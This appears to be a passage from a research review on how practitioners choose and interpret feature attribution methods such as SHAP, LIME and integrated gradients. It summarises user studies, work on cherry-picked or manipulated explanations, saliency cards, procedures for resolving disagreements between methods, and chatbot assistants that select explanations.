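The habit would do less harm if people could tell a wrong explanation from a right one by other means. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using a task where nobody could have expectations. They showed 200 people artificial curves that a simulated AI classified by whether they had a peak or a valley at a certain spot. A heatmap in the style of a feature attribution highlighted part of each curve. For one group it covered the right region exactly, and for the other three it overlapped that region by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

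Participants with correct heatmaps were right 69 per cent of the time. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, they were right 54 and 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 50. Yet 40 and 37 per cent of people in these two groups agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59 per cent of those with correct heatmaps. Of the 98 people in the two groups, six described the pattern that the AI used and 70 described a different one. The task was hard even with correct heatmaps, as 31 of the 51 people who saw them also described the wrong pattern. Baer and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the heatmap looked wrong, but a person who had noticed would be unlikely to have claimed to understand the AI.

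*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, reports that even a random heatmap can increase trust in a model's predictions.

An explanation that matches expectations may also make people check less. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then decided again. Most groups also saw an explanation. Participants spent about 46 per cent less time on the second decision when the suggestion agreed with their first. The researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of the people who saw that explanation failed to follow the instruction. All of them had already given the same answer as the AI. The researchers acknowledge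 that they hid the instruction too well, and it tested attention rather than the ability to spot a false attribution. The participants were also paid volunteers judging predictions, not choosing between attributions. Still, a data scientist who finds the expected features at the top of a chart has a similar reason to stop reading.

### Choosing on purpose

What an honest analyst does by instinct, somebody with something to hide can do deliberately. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, describe three ways to get a preferred explanation without touching the model or the data:

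- switch to another explanation method;
- keep the method and change its settings or implementation;
- rerun a method that uses random samples until it returns something suitable.

They expect switching methods from one customer to the next to attract more attention than the other two, because the format of the explanation may change. In each case the explanation remains technically correct. A bank that favours one demographic group could tell a rejected applicant that doubling her income would have got her the loan, and leave out that belonging to the favoured group would have too. The motives they list include avoiding blame, promoting a political view and making money. The paper describes scenarios and gives no evidence of how often they occur.

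They borrow a distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, such as a team debugging its own model, several explanations are useful because everyone wants to find the fault. In an adversarial setting, such as a customer who suspects discrimination, the company chooses the explanation and the customer sees only that one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue in itself.

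Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) formally define cherry-picking in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, though for counterfactual explanations rather than feature attributions. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the prediction. Several such changes usually exist, so the provider needs a rule for ranking the explanations, such as preferring those that change the fewest features. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's own rule. In their example, a lender who claims to prefer few changes tells a woman that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work, although being a man would have been enough.

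They then simulated an auditor with full access to the stated procedure. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to prefer the fewest changes. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten people, but found eight explanations that revealed the deception in the first 100. When the provider claimed to rank by distance from the original input instead, the auditor could detect the deception from ten people. Detection was even harder without fixed random seeds. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the version that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes than the honest one. The provider can also look at all the explanations first and then claim to use whichever respectable ranking puts its preferred one first, which Hinns and colleagues call omittance.

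Nobody seems to have run the same audit on attributions, and the definition is hard to apply to them because attribution methods have no accepted ranking to depart from. A faithfulness score could rank them, but different scores favour different methods, so a provider could pick the score after seeing the results. Sharma and colleagues studied a version in which the explanation method stays fixed and the analyst picks the model. Their software searched for accurate models and convenient SHAP values together, and took six minutes on average to find an acceptable model on the datasets susceptible to this. They compare the practice to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant, and note that it can also result from lack of time or experience.

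If a well-meaning analyst keeps adjusting LIME until the list of features looks sensible, readers cannot tell her report from one by someone who was hiding something. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing and publishing the procedure, including the random seeds. For an attribution, that would mean writing down the method, baseline and settings before seeing any scores. They concede that even a reproducible procedure cannot prove that the provider did not try others first.

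### When surprise is useful

When an explanation surprises an expert, something needs checking. Suppose a loan officer sees an attribution of −6 for savings and objects that savings ought to help. The data scientist investigates and finds that the software compared the applicant with someone much richer. Or suppose a clerk entered some customers' savings in pounds and others' in thousands of pounds, and the model learned a false pattern from the mixed units. A faithful explanation would look strange, and investigating it would lead to the error. A data scientist who instead switched to a method whose chart looked normal would leave the error in the data.

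Some indirect evidence suggests that people react to bad explanations and that expertise helps. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which nonsensical explanations reduced trust, and a bird-identification study in which incorrect explanations harmed non-experts in particular. Both findings concern explanations that clash with what people can see for themselves, where expectations are most reliable.

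Surprise works less well as a way of deciding between two explanations, because it prompts checks on only one of them. The plausible one may come from an equally bad baseline that nobody checks. The auditor in the invented example could instead change only a defendant's recorded race and see whether the model's prediction changes. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the six law students who had not taken part in the main test. These students could explore different explanations of the bail classifier, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the classifier. Changing the recorded race can still miss discrimination, since a model that never receives race as an input can discriminate through features correlated with it.

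## Whether practitioners match the method to their question

Familiarity and expectation explain many of the choices that practitioners report, but a practitioner may also have picked a familiar method for the question it answers. To follow the advice to choose by question, practitioners need to state what they want to know, know what question each method answers, match the two, and stop treating the other method's result as a competing answer. Researchers have reasonable evidence on what practitioners know about the methods, but little on the other three steps.

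### Stating a question

Practitioners use explanations for different purposes. Of the 34 respondents to the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to enhance trust, 18 to debug or improve a model and 3 to comply with regulations. On average, respondents had nearly two goals for a single project. Many also had more than one audience, with 21 producing explanations for machine-learning specialists, 17 for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts.

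A goal such as debugging or trust has to be narrowed to a specific question before it can guide the choice of method. Someone debugging the credit model might want to know whether a small typing error in the savings field could change a score, which the gradient shows. Or she might want to know why one applicant scored much lower than a similar one, which Shapley values show if the similar applicant is the baseline. Trust is an even less specific goal, because it describes an effect on the reader. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the general aim as matching a user's mental model of how a system will behave to how it does behave. A user who achieved this for the credit model could explain where an applicant's 14 points came from and also predict what more savings would do, so the aim doesn't favour either method.

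Whether practitioners turn their goals into questions is unknown, partly because of how researchers have published their data. Moshkovitz and colleagues report goals and reasons for choosing a method as separate totals. Krishna and colleagues asked 19 practitioners what they used explanation methods for, which they preferred, and why. The uses included understanding models, debugging them, explaining them to clients, and research. But the paper doesn't show who gave which answer, so readers can't tell whether people who debug models prefer different methods from people who talk to clients. The participant who preferred LIME for capturing "what I actually want to know" is one of five whose answers the researchers published as "intriguing", so probably fewer than one in five participants gave that kind of reason.

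### Knowing what each method answers

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, researchers interviewed 26 people for half an hour each. Fourteen were medical doctors who also did research and used explanations to understand models that diagnose diseases. The other 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Sixteen had more than a year's experience with explanation tools, and the other 10 had between six months and a year.

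Of the 26 practitioners, 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME. None had any understanding of how any other method worked, including the 12 who used gradient-based methods. Yet all 26 read the top five to eight features for each prediction that interested them, and 21 also checked the signs of certain features.

These are self-reports, and they use an odd standard for judging whether people can choose a method. A doctor can choose sensibly without knowing the formula for KernelSHAP's weights, but she needs to know that it compares her patient with a background group, and which group. Still, this baseline is part of how SHAP works, so someone who has no idea how SHAP works is unlikely to know about it. The harder problem is that the reports come from doctors and policy researchers, and data scientists should know more.

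Data scientists did not do much better when Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested them on two tools. One was the SHAP software package. The other fits generalised additive models, which, like the credit model, add up one curve per feature, so anyone can plot the curves and read the model directly. The researchers asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong in their work. They then planted six such problems in a set of 1994 US census records and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists explored the data and models while the researchers watched, each with one randomly assigned tool and a printed tutorial that outlined the mathematics. Six had the additive model, and five had SHAP applied to boosted trees.

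On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age. The model then predicted high incomes at 38, which appeared as a spike in the charts. Four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong. Another saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart correctly showed how the model used age, but this person took it as evidence of how age relates to income.

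The researchers had also included education twice, under two names. A model can split its reliance between two such features, so that each looks less important than education is to the model. Anyone who wants to know whether the model uses education has to look at both scores together. Three of the 11 noticed the duplication.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with an online survey, which gave them 197 usable responses from people with some experience of machine learning. Each participant saw the charts from one tool, with a tutorial to hand, and had to describe what the axes represented. One axis in every chart showed the scores. The researchers sorted the descriptions of that axis as follows:

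| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Scores for one feature across many people | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| Scores for the whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

People in the last column often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct answers. They could not have chosen a method to fit their question, because they did not know that the scores divide up a prediction or what that prediction is compared with.

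The percentages were probably calculated from fewer than the full sample of 197, since no whole number of people out of 197 makes 1.9 per cent. The column of repeated axis titles could include people who knew more but didn't bother to type it partway through a 44-minute survey. The figures also combine the two tools. Participants who had SHAP did worse than the others on multiple-choice questions about reading the charts, so the figures for SHAP alone may be lower. Kaur and colleagues found it hard to separate a general grasp of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

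Even with those allowances, about half the participants misunderstood the scores with a tutorial available. Some participants also saw scrambled charts that showed the least important features as the most important. They were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as confident that the explanation was. Participants who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

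Two of the SHAP users the researchers watched reacted differently to not understanding the tool. One admitted to not fully grasping what SHAP values were, but reasoned that the tool was popular and presumably showed them for a reason. The other could not work out how SHAP arrived at its scores, wanted to go back and check every answer, and began to doubt that it was an interpretability tool. This second user described using such tools as "goal-based communication" and found the output hard to judge without a hypothesis. That view is close to the advice, but it came from someone who had lost faith in the tool. Kaur (2024) describes tools with interactive features such as counterfactual analysis, which lets a user test a hypothesis on the model directly.

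The study is six years old, and practitioners may know SHAP better now. Naqvi (2026) nevertheless writes that interpretability tools have had "mixed success in practice".

The interviewees in the study by Krishna and colleagues were probably better informed, since all 25 used explanation methods daily and 24 said that scores from different methods are not comparable. SHAP's scores add up to the difference between the probability of the predicted class and the model's expected output, but in the paper's summary of the interviewees' account they add up to the probability itself. The credit applicant's score is 14, yet her SHAP scores sum to −6 when she is compared with someone with five years in the job and five thousand in savings. The mistake may be the researchers' rather than the interviewees', but either way it leaves out the comparison, which is what people most need to know about to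 choose a method that fits their question.

### Matching the two

To show that a practitioner did not follow the advice to match the method to the question, a researcher has to know what the practitioner wanted to find out, know that a method that answers it was available, and see the practitioner use a different one. The main studies all lack at least one of these, so researchers can say only that nobody was observed choosing a method based on their question.

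| Evidence | Is the person's purpose known? | Could she choose the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the online study by Krishna and colleagues | No | Yes, one of two |
| Questions about daily work in the same study | Asked, but not linked to the choice | Yes |
| Survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues | Asked, but not linked to the choice | Yes |
| Interviews with 26 doctors and policy researchers | In outline | Presumably |
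| Kaur and colleagues | Yes, the researchers set the tasks | No |

The clearest case of people not following the advice is in the business papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed. These papers state both their method and their purpose, and 42.5 per cent of them used SHAP or LIME scores as evidence about the world. Switching to another attribution method would not have helped, because all of these methods describe a model, and the researchers had not noticed that they were asking about customers or markets.

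The best example of someone following the advice is the participant in the online study who answered that the choice depended on the use case. In one sentence, this person named two possible questions, recognized that the two methods shown addressed them differently, and declined to choose until the purpose was settled, without calling either result wrong. Krishna and colleagues listed six reasons for answering "it depends" but didn't report how many participants gave each. Since at least one participant gave each of the other five reasons, anywhere from one to about 41 of the roughly 46 "it depends" answers could have cited the use case.

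The study gave participants no question to answer, but most people read a chart with some purpose in mind, and the obvious one here was to find out why the defendant had received a high-risk rating. The colour key encouraged this by describing every bar as a contribution to the prediction. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients answer that question relative to a baseline, and LIME does so roughly. All three were among the four methods that participants kept most often. The 62 per cent of responses that named a method were therefore not necessarily mistakes, although the advice to match the method to the question would make "it depends" the correct reply to every prompt.

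On this view, many participants kept a suitable method, but their reasons were mostly about the type of data, familiarity or a paper's standing. A choice can therefore fit the question by luck. To distinguish lucky choices from deliberate ones, researchers cannot just count which methods people keep. They need to ask people for their reasons, including what purpose the method was meant to serve.

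### Letting both results stand

In most of their comments on conflicting explanations, practitioners treat them as competing answers to the same question. The interviewee who had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another concluded that the prediction deserved trust only if the first was right. But if the second method compared the applicant with people who had gone bankrupt twice, a single bankruptcy would correctly count against a denial, and the model could still be sensible.

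One of the 26 doctors and policy researchers described a constant struggle with "worrying about using an incorrect explanation". Twenty-four of them disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and 24 thought reliable accuracy figures were important. Their wish for such figures is reasonable, since explanations can be wrong, but it assumes that each explanation has a single accuracy, when the figure depends on the test.

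Practitioners who run several methods also seem to use the second to check the first. Of the 25 interviewees, 22 almost always run several methods, and 21 counted different top features as a disagreement. Different top features would be unsurprising if interviewees used each method to answer a separate question.

Participants in the online study had less chance to show that they could accept two differing results. They were reminded that they believed the explanations disagreed, and then asked "which explanation would you rely on?" There was no option to keep both, but at least one person did so under "it depends" by combining the two.

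### Four readings of the evidence

The evidence is compatible with several accounts of what practitioners are doing, and different accounts may be true of different people.

The simplest explanation is that practitioners don't know the advice to choose a method by their goal. Half the participants in the survey by Kaur and colleagues misunderstood what the scores were, and someone who misunderstands them has no reason to think that two methods might answer different questions. Five of the 14 people who encounter disagreements at work had no way of resolving them. The timing also supports this. Krishna and colleagues recommend choosing by goal after presenting their results, and the example they cite, Han and colleagues' selection rule, built on their study, so participants can't have read either beforehand. But the idea that attribution methods measure different things is older, and 24 of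 25 interviewees already knew that LIME and SHAP return different quantities. Nobody in these studies asked practitioners whether they had come across the advice.

Another possibility is that practitioners know this but have no usable guide for choosing a method to fit their question. The best support is that even specialists struggle to provide one in the research literature. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting attributions starts with the question, but their matrix of preferred methods is organised by type of data. For tabular data it lists TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME. Participants in the online study gave the same rule, which the researchers classed as an ad hoc heuristic. The matrix includes warnings about correlated features and the handling of absent ones, but a reader in a hurry will mainly remember the method names.

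*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* has the same gap. It proposes a system that would turn a user's question into a suitable explanation. The system would treat "what are the most important features for this prediction" and "which inputs did the model rely on" as the same request, and could answer either with any attribution method. The paper acknowledges that these methods make different assumptions and often give different results, but it leaves the choice to the system's designer. As considerations for that choice, it mentions that LIME is often quicker and that SHAP has a more robust implementation and better support.

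Moshkovitz and colleagues list the choice of settings, such as how LIME should vary the input, as an open problem, which they call perhaps the simplest on their list. They also had a language model answer set questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77 per cent of the papers mainly proposed a new method, and 11 per cent contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions by hand, they agreed with the model 88 per cent of the time. More methods without clearer statements of what they are for would make it harder to match methods to questions.

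Han and colleagues published a guide for matching methods to questions, but it requires users to express their question as a neighbourhood of varied inputs. It doesn't cover users who want to know how much each feature contributed to the loan applicant's score.

There is less evidence that practitioners feel this lack. Eight of the 34 respondents to the 2026 survey said they did not know which method to choose. The rest did not report that difficulty, perhaps because they already chose by habit. Seventeen of the 26 doctors and policy researchers wanted a dialogue system to decide which explanations to run, perhaps because they realised they couldn't make the choice themselves or because they thought it didn't matter.

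The third account, which is kinder to practitioners, is that they may all be asking one question, what the model relied on for this prediction. If so, the methods really are rivals. This fits how the interviewees in both studies read explanations. They go straight to the top features, and most check the signs. Krishna and colleagues quote a description of the set of top features as "the most critical piece of information", which doesn't sound like it comes from someone who has one question for LIME and another for integrated gradients. On this account, a data scientist who sees the job ranked first by one method and savings by another is right to think that at most one of them gives her what she wants to know. She should reject the gradient, because it measures sensitivity, and stay with methods that divide the prediction among the features.

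"What the model relied on" may not have a single answer. In the credit model, the answer changes with the baseline. Even with a fixed baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide a joint effect differently when features interact. A practitioner who thinks she has one question may therefore have two or three, and to follow the advice to match the method to the question, she would have to say which she means. But some of the disagreement is a real conflict over how to divide credit among features, and stating her purpose more carefully may not resolve it.

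Finally, practitioners may match methods to their questions in ways the studies missed. Krishna and colleagues gave participants no purpose, and the list of reasons in the 2026 survey didn't include a method's fit to the question. Practitioners may also choose a class of explanation to suit their question, which nobody examined. The user questions anticipated in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* include which data were most useful for learning and how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. These call for different classes of explanation, not different attribution methods. The 34 respondents to the 2026 survey each used about 1.7 classes of explanation method on average, not counting models that people can read directly, and had about 1.8 goals. These figures are consistent with some respondents using feature attribution for one goal and counterfactual explanations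 for another, but totals can't show whether they did.

A result from Krishna and colleagues counts against this last reading. They asked the 14 people who encounter disagreements at work how they resolve them. The question was open-ended and concerned real projects, which have purposes, yet none of the published categories of answers is choosing by purpose. This is the closest the literature comes to evidence that practitioners do not follow the advice, rather than evidence that nobody has looked.

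The evidence is still weak. The question came straight after five prompts that had pushed people to pick a winner, and the researchers could have classified an answer about purpose as uncertainty. The sample is also small. If one practitioner in ten chose by question, a random sample of 14 would include none of them 23 per cent of the time. If one in five did, the figure would be about 4 per cent. The practice is therefore unlikely to be common among people like these, but it could be either rare or nonexistent.

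## What changes when practitioners get help with the choice

If practitioners rarely match a method to their question because they lack a usable guide, then giving them one should change what they do. Researchers have offered documentation for each method, a procedure for investigating disagreements, displays that put explanations side by side, and assistants that choose the explanation. They have tested most of these on few people or none.

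### Documentation for each method

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) designed a standard document for describing feature attribution methods, which they call saliency methods. Each card opens with a summary of the method's algorithm, an example of its output and references. It then describes the method's ten attributes, a set the researchers drew from 25 papers on methods and 33 evaluations.

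They tried the cards in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with nine people: three machine-learning researchers, three developers of attribution methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. All except the radiologist had used attribution methods. Before showing any cards, the interviewers asked these eight how they decide which method to use. All eight, including the three method developers, went by how popular a method was in earlier work, and two also considered how easy it was to implement. Participants rarely considered how the algorithms differ, and they worried that another method might have been more accurate. One of the developers said that "new methods come out every day" and that reading all the papers takes a lot of time.

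The interviewers then explained the attributes, asked participants to rank them for their own work, and walked them through example cards. The counts below are out of eight, or out of nine for the five attributes marked with an asterisk, which the radiologist also discussed.

| Attribute | What the card records | Essential for | Unimportant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism* | Whether repeated runs give the same scores | 3 | 1 |
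| Hyperparameter dependence* | How much the user's settings matter | 3 | 0 |
| Model agnosticism | Whether the method needs access to the model's internals | 3 | 2 |
| Computational efficiency | How long the method takes | 2 | 5 |
| Semantic directness* | What the scores represent, and how hard that is to explain | 2 | 4 |
| Input sensitivity | Whether scores reflect the model's response to changed inputs | 5 | 2 |
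| Label sensitivity | Whether scores change with the class being explained | 5 | 0 |
| Model sensitivity | Whether scores change when the model changes | 6 | 1 |
| Minimality* | Whether the method highlights only a few features | 2 | 4 |
| Perceptual correspondence* | Whether the picture misleads the eye | 3 | 3 |

For eight of the ten attributes, at least one participant considered the attribute essential and another considered it unimportant. The biologist wanted short lists of features because colleagues would otherwise have to study hundreds of amino acids. One developer wanted long lists, fearing that a short one would leave out a feature the model should not be using. Boggust and colleagues conclude that no method is ideal for every user.

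They also report that participants used the cards to pick a well-suited method in a few minutes. The evidence for this is thin. The paper doesn't list the methods people picked, and the researchers themselves judged whether the methods suited the tasks. No comparison group talked through its needs without seeing a card, so ranking the attributes aloud may have helped as much as the cards did. Four of the nine participants came from the researchers' professional network. Nobody checked whether the new choices led to better conclusions about a model.

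A method can also suit a task for reasons other than the question it answers. One researcher needed a fast method to compute scores for every input in a dataset. The biologist uses models hosted on websites, which rules out methods that need gradients. These are good reasons to exclude a method, but they don't concern what the scores measure. A card covers that under semantic directness, an attribute that four of the nine called unimportant. The baseline appears under hyperparameter dependence, where the warnings can be useful. For example, black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, but integrated gradients with its usual black baseline would give those pixels no importance.

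The interviewers also asked what participants do when methods disagree, but the paper doesn't report any answers. The cards might prevent some disagreements by giving people a reason to settle on one method, but they are less useful to somebody who already has two conflicting lists.

### A procedure for investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for that situation. They describe each attribution method by up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent (the value function), the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing a quantity back through a network. The procedure compares two methods on some of these choices, and an analyst may report a substantive disagreement only if the explanations still differ at the end.

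The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output. A credit model can return a probability of default and a probability of repayment. If one explanation describes default and the other repayment, every score has the opposite sign, so a past bankruptcy gets a positive score in one and a negative score in the other. The features keep the same order of importance, so comparing rankings would not reveal the mistake.

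She also checks that both methods score the same features. The German Credit data records the status of an applicant's checking account as one of four categories, and many models need a separate yes-or-no column for each category. Suppose the four columns score 3, 2, 2 and 1, and loan duration scores 4. A method that scores the columns separately ranks duration first, while one that treats account status as a single feature could give it a score of 8 and rank it above duration. Adding up the column scores before comparing the methods can remove the conflict.

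The next check compares value functions and baselines. In the credit example, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP disagreed only because their baselines differed, so this check would have revealed the cause. Sarpong and Commey don't count dependence on the baseline as a failure unless a researcher leaves the baseline unstated or presents the result as the only correct one. The value function can matter as much. They paraphrase a theorem showing that, for some models with perfectly correlated features, the two usual ways of handling absent features give Shapley values that differ by an arbitrary factor.

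Finally, the analyst measures approximation error by comparing each method with a much more thorough run of itself. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with input 1 and baseline 0, to show how a slope can mislead. The output rises by 0.993, but the slope at the input is only 0.034. Integrated gradients should return 0.993, although software approximates the integral in steps. If it takes the slope at the end of each step, it returns:

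| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| Exact | 0.993 |

The exact Shapley value here is also 0.993, so an analyst who compared it with the ten-step result would see a difference that goes away with more computation.

Some differences remain after every check. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients gave one feature all the credit while Shapley values split it equally, and more computation would not change that. Under the procedure, this would count as a substantive disagreement. But Sarpong and Commey also write that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a path, and these two do not. Either way, the analyst still has to decide how to divide credit for a joint effect.

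The comparison ends earlier for a gradient and a KernelSHAP explanation, because the gradient has no baseline to match. The analyst learns that the two measure different things, but the procedure has no step for finding out what she wanted to know. It also works only if she can find out a method's value function and settings, although some respondents to the 2026 survey were unclear even on how to set the parameters. Sarpong and Commey present the procedure in a survey of methods, and nobody seems to have tested whether data scientists can follow it.

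### Why a faithfulness score doesn't settle the choice

Two of the 14 practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues favoured measuring faithfulness to choose between explanations, but faithfulness metrics also disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared them on explanations for tabular classification and found that they leave users unsure which explanation is the most faithful. For images, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods similarly, so an analyst who consults only a few related metrics may get a biased answer that looks like a consensus.

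*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the metrics share a standard of accuracy but specify it differently, and that accuracy can be assessed only against a definite claim. A practitioner therefore has to decide what an explanation claims about the model before she can choose a metric, which is close to stating her question. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a developer who did something like this. The developer at first expected every method to be faithful, but after discussing the attributes wanted methods to respond to changes in the label and the model, and did not care about input sensitivity.

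### Several explanations side by side

*XALIGN* displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME explanations of a random forest next to decision rules extracted from the same model. Users look for conflicts between them and judge these against what they know about the subject. They compare by eye because the tool does not measure agreement.

On the German Credit data, all three methods show that being among the youngest applicants raises the predicted risk. TreeSHAP and LIME show that being older often lowers it, while KernelSHAP gives attributions near zero at those ages. The paper suggests that the effect of age is weaker than that of loan duration or amount, or more sensitive to the method. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values for the same model. If they used the same output, background data and treatment of absent features, the difference between them is approximation error;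 otherwise, their values come from different comparisons. The display shows users that the attributions need checking, but they still need a procedure like the one above to find out why the methods disagree.

Three experts, two in visualisation and one in weather data, each tried the tool in a single session, thinking aloud as they worked. All three agreed that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The main tasks used a weather dataset on which the three attribution methods agreed closely, apart from the strength of the effects, so we can learn little from the sessions about what experts do when attributions conflict.

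Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, watched nine people without machine-learning training use explanations that answer different questions. A neural network had scored an applicant for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw a SHAP explanation, a counterfactual explanation that shows the smallest changes that would raise the score to 50, and curves showing how the score changes as one feature varies. They had to answer four questions that no single explanation covers: which features mattered most, whether a feature's current value had helped, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant should change.

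When participants saw one explanation at a time, they correctly read what it displayed, but they also used it to answer the other questions. Four of the nine assumed that a feature's SHAP score shows what changing the feature would do. By the same reasoning, the applicant in the credit example would expect more points for staying longer in her job. All nine judged a feature's importance by the shape or steepness of its curve.

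Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these readings, although the dashboard contained every answer. Participants tended to pick an explanation they found intuitive and use it for several questions. One ranked the features by the curves and treated the SHAP explanation as confirmation. Another thought the SHAP chart made no sense and relied on the curves alone. The participants were lay people, and data scientists may do better, but practitioners in the earlier studies reported a similar habit of choosing a favourite explanation and using the others to confirm it.

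### Telling people what an explanation cannot answer

Xuan and colleagues also gave the nine participants a chatbot that used a language model to work out what a person wanted to know and then ran a suitable explanation method. Participants often kept their misconceptions even after getting the right information. One had learned about SHAP scores from the chatbot but still believed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the important ones. The chatbot had never explained why the counterfactual explanation could not show which features were important.

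The researchers then built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which adds that step. It identifies what the person wants to know and compares this with a hand-written description of the explanation on the screen, including what it cannot show. If the two don't match, the chatbot explains why and supplies an explanation that answers the question. Ordinary software calculates the scores, so the language model cannot invent them.

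An online study tested the Navigator with 316 people. Each person saw either SHAP explanations or curves for two applicants, under one of three conditions: the explanation alone with a brief note, a chatbot that only explained the limits, or the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

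| Share of correct answers | Explanation alone | Limits explained | Limits explained and another explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, questions it cannot answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, questions they cannot answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People also improved on the questions that SHAP can answer, so they did not simply learn to answer "cannot tell" every time. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, the SHAP figures imply overall scores of about 44 and 72 per cent for the first and last conditions, but the paper reports slightly higher scores of 49.3 and 76.0. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

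Some of the gain could come from extra time, since people spent six or seven minutes with a chatbot and those who saw only the explanation had no comparable task. No group in the online test used a chatbot that supplied the right explanation without discussing limits, so the case for discussing them rests partly on the nine interviews. Most participants knew little about AI, and Xuan and colleagues recommend testing experts next.

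A more important limit for this report is that the Navigator matches questions to classes of explanation. It uses SHAP for any question about which features mattered to a prediction, so nobody in the study had to choose between SHAP and another attribution method. Even so, the study is the best evidence that people can learn to connect an explanation with the question it answers, which participants did within about 15 minutes.

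### Letting the software choose

Many users would rather not learn to choose between explanation methods themselves. In the 2022 interviews with doctors and policy researchers, 17 of the 26 wanted a dialogue system to decide which explanations to run. Vlases and Morrison (2026) defend this preference in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*. They argue that conventional tools make users translate a doubt in ordinary language into a choice of technique, which many cannot do, and they propose having a group of language-model agents do this for them.

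One such assistant, in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), uses GPT-4 to match a typed question to one of several ready-made explainers, including SHAP, and to write up the result. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) summarises what appears to be the test of this assistant, in which 306 people judged loan applications using it, a fixed dashboard or a rule-based assistant. The GPT-4 assistant's natural, persuasive answers made people more engaged and increased their perceived trust in the AI system. Greater trust may not benefit people if they cannot tell when an explanation is wrong.

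These assistants start with the user's question, as the advice to choose by question recommends, but people seldom type a complete question. If the credit applicant asks "Why did I get this score?", an assistant can reasonably choose SHAP. The answer then depends on the background data that a developer picked beforehand. To follow the advice fully, the assistant would have to ask whom she wants to be compared with, but it can match her question to a ready-made explainer without asking.

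Automating the choice moves responsibility to whoever lists the available methods, sets their baselines and describes their limits. That person can do the work carefully once for thousands of users, which may be more realistic than expecting each user to do it, but any mistakes also affect all of those users. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) warns that an assistant that relies on unreliable tools can produce fluent, plausible explanations that are fundamentally wrong.

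The radiologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed similarly worried that software vendors might leave a setting at an unsuitable value, with life-or-death consequences. A radiologist who ran two methods might at least notice that they conflicted, but one who used an assistant that returns a single explanation per question would not see the conflict.
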